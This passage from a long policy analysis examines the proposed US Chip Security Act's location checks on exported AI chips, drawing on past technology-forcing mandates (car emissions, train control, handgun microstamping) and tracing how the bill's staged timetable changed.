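Huang also abandoned his 2025 position that there was no evidence of diversion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published on 5 December, reports that he testified that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. He could have learned of it after making his earlier remark, but legislators still have reason to ask for evidence the next time Nvidia describes the problem as small.

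### Representative Foster's account

On 12 November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act. Foster said that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

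The account is plausible. Nvidia had already said that software checks were feasible to develop, and it had built location software by the time of the interview. Foster has also designed computer chips, so he is less likely than most legislators to have misunderstood a technical answer.

However, Foster's account is one sponsor's recollection, and it helps his bill. Nvidia's failure to respond doesn't confirm it. It is also unclear what "this" referred to. A company could truthfully say it can manage inspections and written statements without having any tracking technology. Foster's account, as reported, doesn't specify an accuracy, a date or a type of smuggler.

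Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting tracking tools voluntarily if it could. The answer might have shown whether the obstacle was cost, customers' objections or doubts about the method. The account gives Congress a good reason to ask Nvidia the question in writing, but it is weak evidence that tracking would catch smugglers.

### Building a check and stopping smugglers

Nvidia's engineers could tell Foster that they can build a location check while SIA tells Congress that nobody knows whether such checks would work, and both could be honest. The engineers know the chip well enough to judge whether they can build the check. Whether it would reduce smuggling also depends on smugglers' methods, customers' networks and the number of investigators, which no chipmaker controls.

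An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 chips, of which 700 are recent enough to run the check. The smugglers defeat it on 200 of these, so it flags the other 500. But it also flags many honest owners' chips that are broken or have slow connections, and investigators have time to follow up only one flag in five. They trace 100 of the diverted chips, so 90 per cent go untraced even though the engineers delivered a working check. The check might still be worthwhile, especially if it deters some smugglers from trying.

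Chips can reach Chinese users in ways that a location check would not detect. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, senior fellow Chris McGuire describes how suppliers shipped chips to Megaspeed without a licence because it was a Singapore company on paper. Critics suspect it was a front for Chinese buyers, while Megaspeed says the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. A location check could expose such a scheme only if someone moved the chips to China.

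Voltgrid News reports a similar caution from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which said ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, officials could tell Singapore from Shenzhen but couldn't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Nobody can yet calculate what share of smuggling a check would stop, because the total is unknown. McGuire thought that the most important purpose of the December hearings was to learn how many chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies, and that Huang "could not, or would not" provide the number. Huang told senators that knowing who ultimately uses the chips was "a real problem", because many of those users aren't Nvidia's customers.

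### The record of compliance-cost forecasts

Claims that a rule would be ruinously expensive have a longer track record than claims about chips. The best-known study is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), in which the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with later estimates of actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on the environment or workplace safety. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25 per cent of the later estimate. Forecasters overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3.

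The overestimates of total cost are weaker support for discounting warnings about cost than they appear. For rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasters underestimated the cost per unit, such as the price of fitting one filter, about as often as they overestimated it. Many totals were too high because forecasters had misjudged how much work a rule would cause.

Suppose an agency expects 10,000 factories to fit a $1,000 filter each, for a total of $10 million. If only 6,000 do, the total is $6 million, even though the agency got the price of a filter right. If the other 4,000 ignored the rule, the air is also dirtier than the agency promised. The Chip Security Act could likewise cost less than expected without being a success, if many owners never enrolled their chips.

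Forecasters consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Harrington and his colleagues thought unexpected innovation was an important reason. The Chip Security Act creates no such market, but it lets companies choose their methods, which might also help them find cheaper ones.

Most of the forecasts in the study came from regulators, so the study is only indirect evidence about industry. Industry made a well-known error about acid rain. Before Congress created a market in sulphur dioxide permits in 1990, industry forecasts of the cost of cutting a ton of emissions ran as high as $1,500. In the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton mostly sold for less than $200. Exaggeration explains only part of the gap, because deregulation of the railways had made low-sulphur coal much cheaper to transport, as the economists Richard Schmalensee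 and Robert Stavins noted in 2013.

Later evidence doesn't support a rule that costs always come in below the forecast. *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a White House Office of Management and Budget review of 47 federal rules, concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more than costs. Someone who halved every cost forecast would have to be equally suspicious of the benefits that supporters promised.

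Officials can also badly underestimate costs. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that new rules on companies' financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would cost about $91,000 per company a year, excluding auditors' fees. In 2005 the trade group Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. Excluding auditors' fees, the average was about $3 million, more than thirty times the SEC's estimate. The companies surveyed were larger than average, so the true gap was probably smaller.

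Much of the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley came from documenting and checking internal procedures. Inventories and ownership attestations, which look like the easy way to comply with the Chip Security Act, could require similar work. Supporters' own cost estimates for remote checks have also risen since 2024.

### Four tests for a claim of infeasibility

This record doesn't justify a standard discount for industry claims. Legislators can learn more by putting four questions to whoever makes the claim.

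- Is it specific? It should identify the method that would fail, on which chips, against whom, and by what date.
- Is it in writing? A signed statement can be quoted back to its author, who then has a reason to be careful.
- Can outsiders check it? They need measurements, a cost breakdown or access to the product.
- Does it fit the company's own products? A company that sells a feature to its customers will struggle to argue that the feature can't exist, though it may still doubt that the feature works against thieves.

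The same questions apply to claims that a mechanism is feasible, including the one Foster attributes to Nvidia.

| Claim | Specific | In writing | Open to checking | Consistent with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations' letter, July 2025 | In part: it identifies missing tests and isolated sites | Yes | Missing tests, yes; costs and harms, no | In part: Nvidia had called software checks feasible to develop, but not proven |
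| SIA's statement, March 2026 | No | Yes | Only "new" and "untested" | Doubtful for Nvidia, which had demonstrated location software |
| Nvidia's reply, October 2026 | No: it discusses the amount of smuggling | Yes | Partly, against estimates of smuggling | Awkward: Nvidia promoted the software against smuggling the next month |
| Nvidia's private remark, as Foster recalls it | No | No | Only if Nvidia answers | Yes |

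A company could pass all four tests. It might report, with measurements, that the time one of its older chip models takes to sign a reply varies unpredictably by 20 milliseconds. At 200 km per millisecond, that variation alone would add 200 × 20 / 2 = 2,000 km of uncertainty to the calculated distance, too much to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or southern China. An independent laboratory could repeat the measurements on a few rented chips. If the results held up, Congress could require inspections for that model and keep remote checks for newer ones.

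## Can a legal mandate make an immature mechanism ready?

The trade associations that oppose the Chip Security Act treat the lack of large-scale tests as a reason not to legislate. Many American environmental lawyers would see it as a reason to go ahead. They defend technology-forcing rules, which deliberately set standards that industry can't yet meet. In the 1970s, one such rule put catalytic converters in most new American cars within five years. Another gave American railroads automatic braking, but five years late. A third, on handguns in California, had produced no compliant models when a court blocked it after 16 years.

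### The argument for legislating first

Companies usually know best what their products could do, but a company facing regulation gains nothing by revealing that it could do better. A carmaker that fits an expensive exhaust control pays the whole cost of cleaner air for everyone, and loses sales to rivals that don't fit one. Even a company that expects a rule has a reason to wait, because it can't recover money spent on new equipment if the rule changes. Glazer and Lave (1994), in *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, use this "rational incentive to delay irreversible investments" to help explain why fuel-economy rules improved American cars more than rising petrol prices did. A deadline that binds every company removes the disadvantage of going first, if companies believe the government will enforce it.

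On this view, legislators who wait for proof that a technology is ready may wait forever, because the companies best able to provide it are the ones that would have to pay. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law Professors File Amicus Brief in Defense of Technology-Forcing* (2017) quotes a court brief by 13 California professors, who argued that requiring better technology than the market offers is the "defining feature" of technology-forcing laws, "not a bug".

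In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require exhaust controls on new cars, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The county's lawyers advised that any such rule would be void until somebody had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on sale. So the county waited, and carmakers had no reason to perfect one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of emission controls.

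The theory has a limit that its supporters don't always mention. The National Research Council calls a standard technology-forcing when the technology to meet it has worked in an experiment or a pilot but is not yet in wide commercial use. Meeting such a standard requires much less than inventing a new technology. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), in *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy*, quote a warning from David Gerard and Lester Lave, who studied the car rules, that "it is not possible to force invention". Kohler and colleagues add that a mandate can also push an industry into the wrong technology and keep it there.

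Legislators can reduce that second danger by writing a performance standard, which sets a result and lets companies choose how to reach it, instead of a technology standard, which names the method. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that both can force development, but only a performance standard lets a company switch to a better method if the expected one works poorly.

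### Car emissions and the catalytic converter

On the last day of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 90 per cent cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by the 1975 model year. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Nobody knew how carmakers would do it. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said the law might require industries "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

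Congress also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 standards for one year, and the National Academy of Sciences would study whether carmakers could meet them. A company that wanted the suspension had to establish that it had tried in good faith and that effective technology was not available. This requirement addressed the problem of secretive companies, which could no longer gain time by saying nothing.

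Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied in the spring of 1972. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) describes the evidence EPA had. Carmakers and their suppliers had run 500 test vehicles. One met the limits, and none had completed the 50,000 miles that the law treated as a car's useful life. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, complained that companies often failed to describe the car they had tested or explain why it did badly. His staff adjusted the results for fuel, wear and the differences between prototypes and production cars, and he concluded that the companies could "probably" comply. He refused all five applications, although the Academy had found that the necessary technology was "not available at this time".

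The companies sued, arguing that "available" technology had to exist when they applied. The D.C. Circuit rejected this because engineers could keep improving a design during the two years before production. But it held that EPA's forecast needed a reasoned basis and could not be "crystal ball" inquiry, and it sent the case back to the agency. In April, EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973) gave the carmakers their extra year, with looser interim standards for 1975. Even so, General Motors' chairman said he was "dismayed", Time reported, and Henry Ford II promised to explore every legal means of softening the rules.

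After more delays, Congress finally set the deadline for the full cut in hydrocarbons at 1980 and for the full cut in carbon monoxide at 1981. It also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Yet the catalytic converter arrived on time. No new car sold in the United States in 1974 had one, but about 81 per cent of those sold in 1975 had the first type, which removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. An improved type that also removed nitrogen oxides spread from 1981. According to Legal Planet, tailpipe emissions of nitrogen oxides and organic compounds fell by more than 95 per cent over 30 years.

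The technology for a 90 per cent cut in car emissions did not exist in 1970, so it would have been wrong to tell Congress that it did. Carmakers later developed it under pressure, but about five years behind schedule.

It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. Lee and colleagues studied three decades of patents and found that American companies patented more emission controls than usual between 1970 and 1974, even after allowing for what foreign companies were doing. That timing is consistent with the law having an effect, but a more direct measure, the money companies spent on complying, had no significant relationship with these patents. They attribute this to the inclusion of the 1980s, when no new limits came in, which they say obscured the relationship in the average.

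The law on cars was also not enough by itself. Lead in petrol ruins catalytic converters, so they would have been useless without unleaded fuel, which oil companies had to supply and petrol stations had to sell.

### The same carmakers and the airbag

The same companies faced a similar demand for airbags at the same time. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring automatic crash protection, by which it meant airbags. It later set deadlines of 1973 and 1974, but airbags didn't become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that airbags were no harder or costlier to adopt than converters, and attribute the different outcome to politics and to how the agencies carried out the rules.

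Part of their explanation is who could grant a delay. The road safety agency could postpone its own deadline, so carmakers had reason to keep lobbying it. EPA could suspend its standards only once, and after that the companies needed an Act of Congress for any further delay. Even so, companies seem to have differed in how seriously they took EPA's threats. According to Kohler and colleagues' summary of earlier work by Gerard and Lave, General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that anyone would enforce the law.

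Lee and colleagues think this explanation treats the technology as a "black-box". General Motors sold cars with airbags in 1974, but it stopped after poor sales and a controversy over whether airbags could hurt people sitting out of position. A regulator has good reason to hesitate over a device that might injure its user, and a converter raised no comparable worry. Both explanations are probably partly true, but two cases aren't enough to separate them.

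### Automatic train control

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a stop signal, take a curve too fast or run into another train. In 2008 Congress required it on main lines that carried passengers or certain dangerous chemicals, with a deadline of 31 December 2015.

Most railroads were going to miss the deadline. They needed equipment on locomotives, along the track and in control centres, and radio links between all three. They also faced delays unrelated to engineering. Railroads told government auditors that a permitting process had interrupted installation for a year, according to Inside GNSS's *Positive Train Control Postponed*. Five smaller operators, including commuter lines in Philadelphia and southern California, still expected to finish on time.

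The industry lobbied hard for more time, and about two months before the deadline Congress passed a law moving it to the end of 2018. The law also allowed extensions to the end of 2020, but only for railroads that met set conditions, and only for what the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* calls "non-hardware, operational aspects". A railroad could therefore get two more years to test its software, but not to start buying equipment. Regulators threatened to fine railroads at least $5,000 a day if they failed to submit a plan (Transport Topics' *US Regulators Warn Railroads About New Safety Deadline*).

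Connecting the systems took longest. American railroads run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives have to work with another company's signals. GAO found that only 7 of the 31 railroads that needed to link their systems with others had done so by the end of 2019. A year later, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that train control was operating on all 57,536 required miles.

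The mandate eventually succeeded, but it took 12 years instead of seven. A legislator who voted for it in 2008 expecting protection by 2015 had received a poor forecast.

### Handgun microstamping

In microstamping, a gun's maker etches microscopic characters inside the weapon, usually on the firing pin, and each shot stamps them onto the cartridge case. Police who find a case at a crime scene could then read the gun's make, model and serial number from it. A 2007 California law required microstamping on every new model of semiautomatic pistol, with characters in at least two places.

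The law was due to take effect in 2010, provided that the state's Department of Justice certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer "unencumbered by any patent restrictions". The department issued the certification in May 2013. The state's Attorney General later told the California Supreme Court, in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), that the certification confirmed only the absence of patent restrictions, not that the technology was available. The requirement therefore began without anyone having to show that a manufacturer could build the gun.

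Gun makers responded differently from carmakers. Smith & Wesson announced in 2014 that it would withdraw some guns from California instead of complying, according to Reason. Refusing was fairly easy because models already on the state's approved list could stay on sale without microstamping. Gun makers did adapt to earlier rules when they knew how. Those rules required a new pistol to show whether it was loaded and to be unable to fire with its magazine removed, and 32 pistols that met them joined the list before the microstamping requirement began.

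The industry's trade association sued, citing a line in California's civil code that "the law never requires impossibilities". The Washington Examiner's *California Supreme Court throws out lawsuit challenging unusual bullet identification law* reported that the state's lawyers called the technology "emerging" and said that legislators often pass laws to force industries to innovate. In 2018 the court unanimously refused to strike the law down. It assumed for the sake of argument that nobody could comply, and held that this was not a reason to invalidate a statute. The ruling kept the law in force but had no effect on whether anyone would build a gun that met its requirements.

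In March 2023 a federal judge blocked the requirement, finding that it probably violated the constitutional right to bear arms. He noted that "no firearm manufacturer in the world" made a gun with the feature (Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law* (2023)). The state has appealed. On 3 September 2026, California added 25 new models without the required marks to its list. The gun owners' group behind the case credited the judge's order in an alert (CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026)).

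A second California law, signed in September 2023, replaced the old requirement with one that begins in 2028, and only if the state first finds that microstamping works and that microstamping parts or guns are on the market. The state could have asked both questions in 2007. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* records that the department made the first finding in July 2025, for engraved firing pins. Its decision on market availability is due by July 2027.

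### What separated the outcomes

ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) reviews the research on environmental rules and lists 12 conditions that make innovation more likely but don't guarantee it, among them credible enforcement, performance standards and regulators who understand the industry. In one of its examples, power companies met sulphur limits with scrubbers that turned out to be fairly cheap, although the industry had predicted bankruptcy. In another, California had to scale back a 1990 rule on zero-emission cars because carmakers couldn't build them at a reasonable cost.

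Five conditions matter most for the three mandates.

| Condition | Car emissions | Train control | Microstamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile, on a set test | Certified systems on listed miles of track | Readable marks from each shot |
| Nearby solution | Catalysts, with one test car already passing | Existing systems on some lines | No compliant gun on sale by 2023 |
| Few producers | A handful of carmakers | About 40 railroads | Many, with other states to sell in |
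| Believable penalty | No approval, no sale of new cars | Fines, after one retreat by Congress | Loss of new models only |
| Safety valve | One-year suspension, interim limits | Extension with conditions | None for impossibility |

The clearest difference between the three laws is how close a solution was. All three had a measurable target, so that doesn't explain much. In 1972 a single car had passed the emissions test, which was weak evidence of readiness but good evidence that the goal was within reach. *Radical Technology-Forcing*, a law review article, describes a similar pattern across American pollution law, in which companies met nearly all the first round of standards by adding existing technology to the end of the pipe. Mandates seem much better at getting companies to finish and install a technology than at getting them to discover one.

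It also mattered that carmakers had more to lose by refusing. No large carmaker could give up the American market, whereas a gun maker could keep selling its old models in California and its new ones everywhere else.

A safety valve can make a legal threat easier to believe, even though it looks like a weakness. The D.C. Circuit noted that the car industry and its products supported about 28 per cent of American workers outside farming. If EPA could only have shut that industry down or backed away, every carmaker would have expected it to back away. A one-year suspension with interim limits let the agency relax its demands while keeping pressure on carmakers.

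People tend to remember successful mandates. *Complexity and Anticipatory Socio-Behavioral Assessment of Government Attempts to Induce Clean Technologies* looks at mandates for electric vehicles, digital television and new light bulbs, and finds delays, confusion and "at best partial success" in all three, although three cases can't prove a rule.

### Would the conditions hold for AI chips?

AI chips meet some of these conditions better than cars did. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design nearly all of them and release new generations quickly. A required feature could therefore reach most new chips within a few years, and a firmware update might add it to some older ones. The government can also impose a strong penalty by refusing export licences. Whether it would stop a whole industry's exports is as doubtful as it was for cars, but if a company missed a deadline for remote checks, the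 government could use inspections instead, which are less drastic.

How close a solution is depends on the mechanism. Ping-based location verification fits the National Research Council's description fairly well, since engineers have demonstrated it on H100 chips. A deadline could plausibly turn that demonstration into a product. Petrie's off-switches are much further away because nobody has manufactured one. A law requiring them within two or three years would be more like California's 2007 law.

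Suppliers could help less with chip location checks than they did with car emissions standards. Catalyst and reactor makers ran 116 of the 500 test vehicles. They stood to gain from the rule and wanted to prove that the standards were achievable, so EPA had evidence from them. GeoComply and other tracking companies have a similar interest today, but an outside company can't demonstrate a full location check on Nvidia's chips unless Nvidia signs the firmware.

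A mandate on chipmakers would also not cover the work that others have to do, just as the car rules did not cover the supply of unleaded petrol. Someone would still have to run the landmark servers, open data centres' firewalls to them and follow up on chips that don't respond. The railroads' experience suggests that connecting these parts could take longer than building the chip feature.

### Smugglers adapt

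All these comparisons leave out the main difference between pollution and smuggling, which is that smugglers deliberately try to evade controls. Some drivers did tamper with their emission controls, and the National Research Council notes that the first controls encouraged this by making cars drive badly. But these drivers were a minority, and each one affected the emissions of only a single car.

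An invented example shows why the same minority matters more for chips than for cars. Suppose 95 per cent of cars have a control that removes 90 per cent of their pollution, and the remaining 5 per cent have none. Total pollution falls by 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent. Suppose also that exporters sell a million AI chips, and 95 per cent have a location check that nobody can defeat. The other 50,000 have none. If smugglers want 40,000 chips, they can take them all from those 50,000, so the check prevents none of the smuggling.

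In practice the check would still do some good. Smugglers would have to compete for a smaller pool of chips, which would raise their costs, and investigators would know where to look. Even full coverage would not solve the problem, though. A worn-out catalyst affects only one car, but if smugglers found a cheap way to copy a chip's secret key, the method might work on every chip of that model. The mechanism could then be on every chip without catching any smugglers.

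Microstamping has the same weakness. The Department of Justice found that an engraved firing pin can leave a readable mark, but under the new law a gunsmith can install the marked part, so a criminal could presumably file it down or replace it.

So a mandate on chips needs a different kind of target, one that includes an attack. Checking that a chip answers a landmark server is easy, but it shows only that the mechanism is installed. The rule might instead require that a hired team with a month and a set budget fail in 95 of 100 attempts to make a chip in one country pass for a chip in another. The figures are arbitrary, but a laboratory could run the test, just as it can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile. Car regulators also borrow vehicles already on the road, test them again and order recalls if too many fail. Chip regulators would have to repeat their attacks in the same way,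 because smugglers would keep looking for new methods after the chips went on sale.

### Forcing a technology and claiming that it exists

Legislators can defend a mandate on an immature mechanism by saying that the technology doesn't exist yet and the law will bring it about, as Muskie did in 1970, or by saying that it exists and companies merely refuse to use it. The first argument requires a promising prototype, companies that have too much to lose by refusing, and a plan for what happens if they fail to develop the technology. The second requires a test showing that the mechanism works.

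The Chip Security Act's supporters have mostly used the second argument. Representative Foster called the technology "readily available", and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it "proven". The Action Fund came closest to the first argument when it replied that global validation requires deployment. That is a case for learning by doing, which doesn't fit well with calling the technology "proven". Burga's proposal to set higher export limits for chips with approved features also resembles forcing, but it uses a reward instead of a penalty.

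Whether sponsors argue that a mechanism is ready or that a mandate will make it ready affects how legislators write the law. Legislators who believe the mechanism already exists will see little need for a long lead time, an interim standard or an escape clause, all of which the Clean Air Act turned out to need. The argument also affects who takes the blame for delays. When carmakers missed the 1975 standards, Congress could say that it had asked for something difficult. A sponsor who had promised a proven technology would find a delay much harder to explain, and opponents could use it against the next proposal.

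Supporters of a mandate have a political reason to avoid the open argument, since "this may not work yet" is a hard way to ask for votes. But Muskie's bill passed, and California's lawyers won their case while calling microstamping "emerging". Supporters of location checks could argue openly for forcing the technology. They could say that engineers have made the checks work on chips whose owners cooperate, that chipmakers have little reason to pay for the remaining work, and that Congress should set a date and a test. They could promise a better-tested feature on new chips, though not a fall in smuggling. Trade associations could no longer answer that the technology is untested, because supporters would already have said so. The associations would have to show that no solution was near, or that the mechanism would cost more than it was worth even if it worked.

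## How do study-first clauses and staged mandates deal with doubtful feasibility?

Legislators who doubt that a mechanism works can still vote for it if the bill includes a study-first clause or a staged mandate. A study-first clause requires an official assessment before a technical requirement takes effect. A staged mandate imposes an easier requirement first and harder ones later, often depending on what officials find. The Chip Security Act began in May 2025 as a staged mandate. In June 2026 its House sponsor proposed a version that added a study before the first stage, set later deadlines and weakened the second stage.

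### How the Act's timetable changed

The first House text, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. It also gave the Secretary a year to study harder mechanisms, including workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to change how smuggled chips function. If the Secretary judged any of them appropriate, exporters would have to add them within two years of the study, and so within three years overall.

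The 15 July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the first deadline to one year and listed several ways to comply. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text. In June Huizenga (2026) proposed adding the study-first version to the House's annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

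| Version | First requirement | Limits on it | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2025 | Location verification within 180 days | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment | Study within one year; harder mechanisms up to two years after it |
| House draft, July 2025 | Location verification within one year, with audits and company certifications among the options | Same wording, plus a waiver tied to foreign competition | Study within two years; "enhanced" mechanisms up to two years after it |
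| Committee substitute, March 2026 | Within one year, a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country | Same wording, plus "to the maximum extent practicable" | Reports to Congress on how well the mechanisms work |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Report at 210 days, proposed rules at 270, requirement at one year | Same wording, plus consistency with the report's recommendations, and a waiver | Study at two years, then yearly for three years; the Secretary may add enhancements |
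| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Leaders planned to add the Act | Wording not reported | Wording not reported |

Rehman (2026) assumes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but the trade associations' joint letter can't have been the cause, because they sent it six days after the date on the draft that already had the longer deadline. A year also fits the evidence better than 180 days. Avellar and Grunewald later estimated that ping-based checks would take about a year to introduce, and 180 days matched only the most optimistic estimate.

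The mechanism's purpose also changed. The 2025 versions required it to verify a chip's location. Since March 2026 it has had to verify whether a chip has illegally reached a "destination of concern", which the June text defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. Ping-based checks suit this requirement because they can often rule out China even when they can't identify a building. But a chip that goes to the wrong company in Malaysia has not reached a destination of concern. The original bill required licence holders to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong user, and the June text has no equivalent duty.

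The second stage became much weaker as the bill was revised. By June 2026 the study no longer had to cover workload verification or ways to change smuggled chips; the July 2025 draft appears to strike out both. Under the original bill, the Secretary had to mandate any mechanism that the study showed to be appropriate, whereas under the June text the Secretary "may" do so. The last yearly study would come five years after enactment, and the Secretary would have two more years to act on it, so a tougher requirement could take up to seven years.

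### What would count as feasible?

All four House versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which is up to a year before the requirement begins. Suppose the president signs the Act in December 2026 and Nvidia finishes a much more secure timing check the following August. On a strict reading, the Secretary couldn't require the new check in the first stage, because it wasn't feasible in December. On a looser reading, the Secretary could, because timing a signed reply was already feasible in December and the new check is a better way of doing it. A company that didn't want to install the check would argue for the strict reading.

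Because the date is fixed, companies don't have to invent anything, which makes the clause nearly the opposite of a technology-forcing rule. But the clause doesn't say what "feasible" means. A ping-based check is feasible today on a few chips whose owners cooperate, but nobody has shown that it would work on a million chips when some of the owners are smugglers. The European Commission defined a similar phrase in its guidelines on marking AI content. Here the Commerce Secretary would have to define it.

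The biggest change between March and June 2026 is in the wording next to this clause. The March version applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version applies it only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the Secretary's own report to Congress. Those recommendations must be technically feasible, effective at detecting smuggling and cost-effective, and must also ensure US technology leadership. A Secretary could therefore reject an effective check because foreign customers disliked it. That may be a reasonable decision, but Congress would need the report to distinguish it from a finding about the technology.

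To use the waiver, the Secretary must determine that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security. The Secretary must also find that other export powers haven't dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rules. The failure of a location check would not by itself meet these conditions. Congress would get a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, compared with seven days in the July 2025 draft.

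The June text of the Act provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This doesn't forbid either one, although some supporters describe the Act as ruling out kill switches. The text also leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged.

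The hardware provision also means that the first stage would probably rely on the secret keys in current chips, without stronger physical protection.

### Audits and written statements

The Act's definition of a chip security mechanism does more than any other clause to make the Act feasible. In the June text, the term covers on-site audits or inventories, periodic ownership attestations, ping-based location verification, and anything else that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Ireland might only have to sign a statement, while a new distributor in Malaysia might have to accept inspections and pings.

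Huizenga required the statements to come from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal. Most importantly, these conditions would exclude the typical shell company, but an approved company's statements would still need auditing.

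Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, rightly points out that the definition calls the audits "periodic", which doesn't mean random or unannounced. A company that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, perhaps with dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case. The Secretary could fix this through the regulations without waiting for new technology.

### What can change in 60 days?

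Under the June text, the Secretary would start the assessment on the day the Act became law, report to Congress within 210 days and publish proposed rules within 270. The 60 days between the two deadlines is very little time to turn a study into regulations. But the report must identify the mechanisms that the Secretary "plans to propose", so officials would have to choose them, and probably draft much of the rule, before sending it.

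The 60 days between the report and the proposed rules are mainly useful as a warning to Congress, and how useful depends on when they fall. If the president signed the Act on 20 December 2026, the report would be due on 18 July 2027 and the proposed rules on 16 September. Congress is usually away for most of August, so its committees would have only a few working weeks to question anyone about the report.

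Officials would have a better chance to make changes in the 95 days between the proposed and final rules. Federal agencies often give the public 30 to 60 days to comment, which would leave 35 to 65 days to read the comments and revise the rule. Officials could adjust which companies may sign attestations or how long an owner has to repair a chip that stops responding, but they would struggle to replace one mechanism with another.

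Companies would have even less time to prepare. The final rule and the requirement have the same one-year deadline, so a Secretary who used all the time available would publish the rule on the day it took effect. A chipmaker that waited for the proposed rule would have 95 days to build a location check, but even the most optimistic published estimate for building one is about six months. Companies could start earlier but would risk building the wrong thing. If they wait, then whatever the study finds about pings, the timetable favours audits and attestations, which need no engineering.

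The contents of the study matter more than the gap after it. Under the June text, the first assessment must include a cost analysis, consultation with companies and experts, and recommendations for mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion", but it doesn't have to include a test. In the later assessment, due two years after enactment, officials must examine how easily somebody could tamper with the methods under study and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. By then the first requirement should have been in force for a year. A Secretary could ask these questions in the first 210 days, and would need to do so to say anything useful about smugglers.

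A test on actual chips would also need a manufacturer's help with the firmware. The June text lets the Secretary demand information from chip designers to maintain a register of exported chips, but it doesn't require them to take part in a trial. A chipmaker could stay silent during the assessment without penalty, whereas carmakers had to show good faith to get more time under the Clean Air Act.

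### Ten staff and $12 million

The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimated the cost of the March version. It expected the Bureau of Industry and Security to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. Over about five years that comes to:

10 × $240,000 × 5 = $12 million

The ten employees would have to finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. If all ten worked only on the first assessment for 210 days, their time would cost about $1.4 million, which could pay for a competent review of existing evidence and a modest trial on rented chips. But the bureau would first have to hire people who understand chip security, after the 210 days had already started. The money is also uncertain, since the Congressional Budget Office made its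 estimate subject to later funding. The defence bill authorises policy and spending but doesn't provide the money, so the deadlines could start running before the budget arrived.

Enforcement would stretch the ten staff much further. The final rule may require companies to notify the bureau whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country. At the supercomputing centre's fault rate, broken chips alone could produce about 4,500 notices a year for every million chips, or 450 for each employee, which is nearly two every working day. Owners would get a reasonable time to repair a chip that stops responding or explain why it did. That should settle many of these cases, but the bureau would again be relying largely on the owners' accounts.

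The estimate makes more sense if companies do most of the checking. The Congressional Budget Office describes the bureau as requiring exporters to incorporate the mechanisms, and lists no spending on landmark servers or teams of inspectors. A government-run network of landmark servers could use up the whole $12 million in its first year at the higher estimates of its cost. If chipmakers ran the servers and the bureau reviewed their reports, ten people might be enough to keep the system going, but they could not independently verify that it worked.

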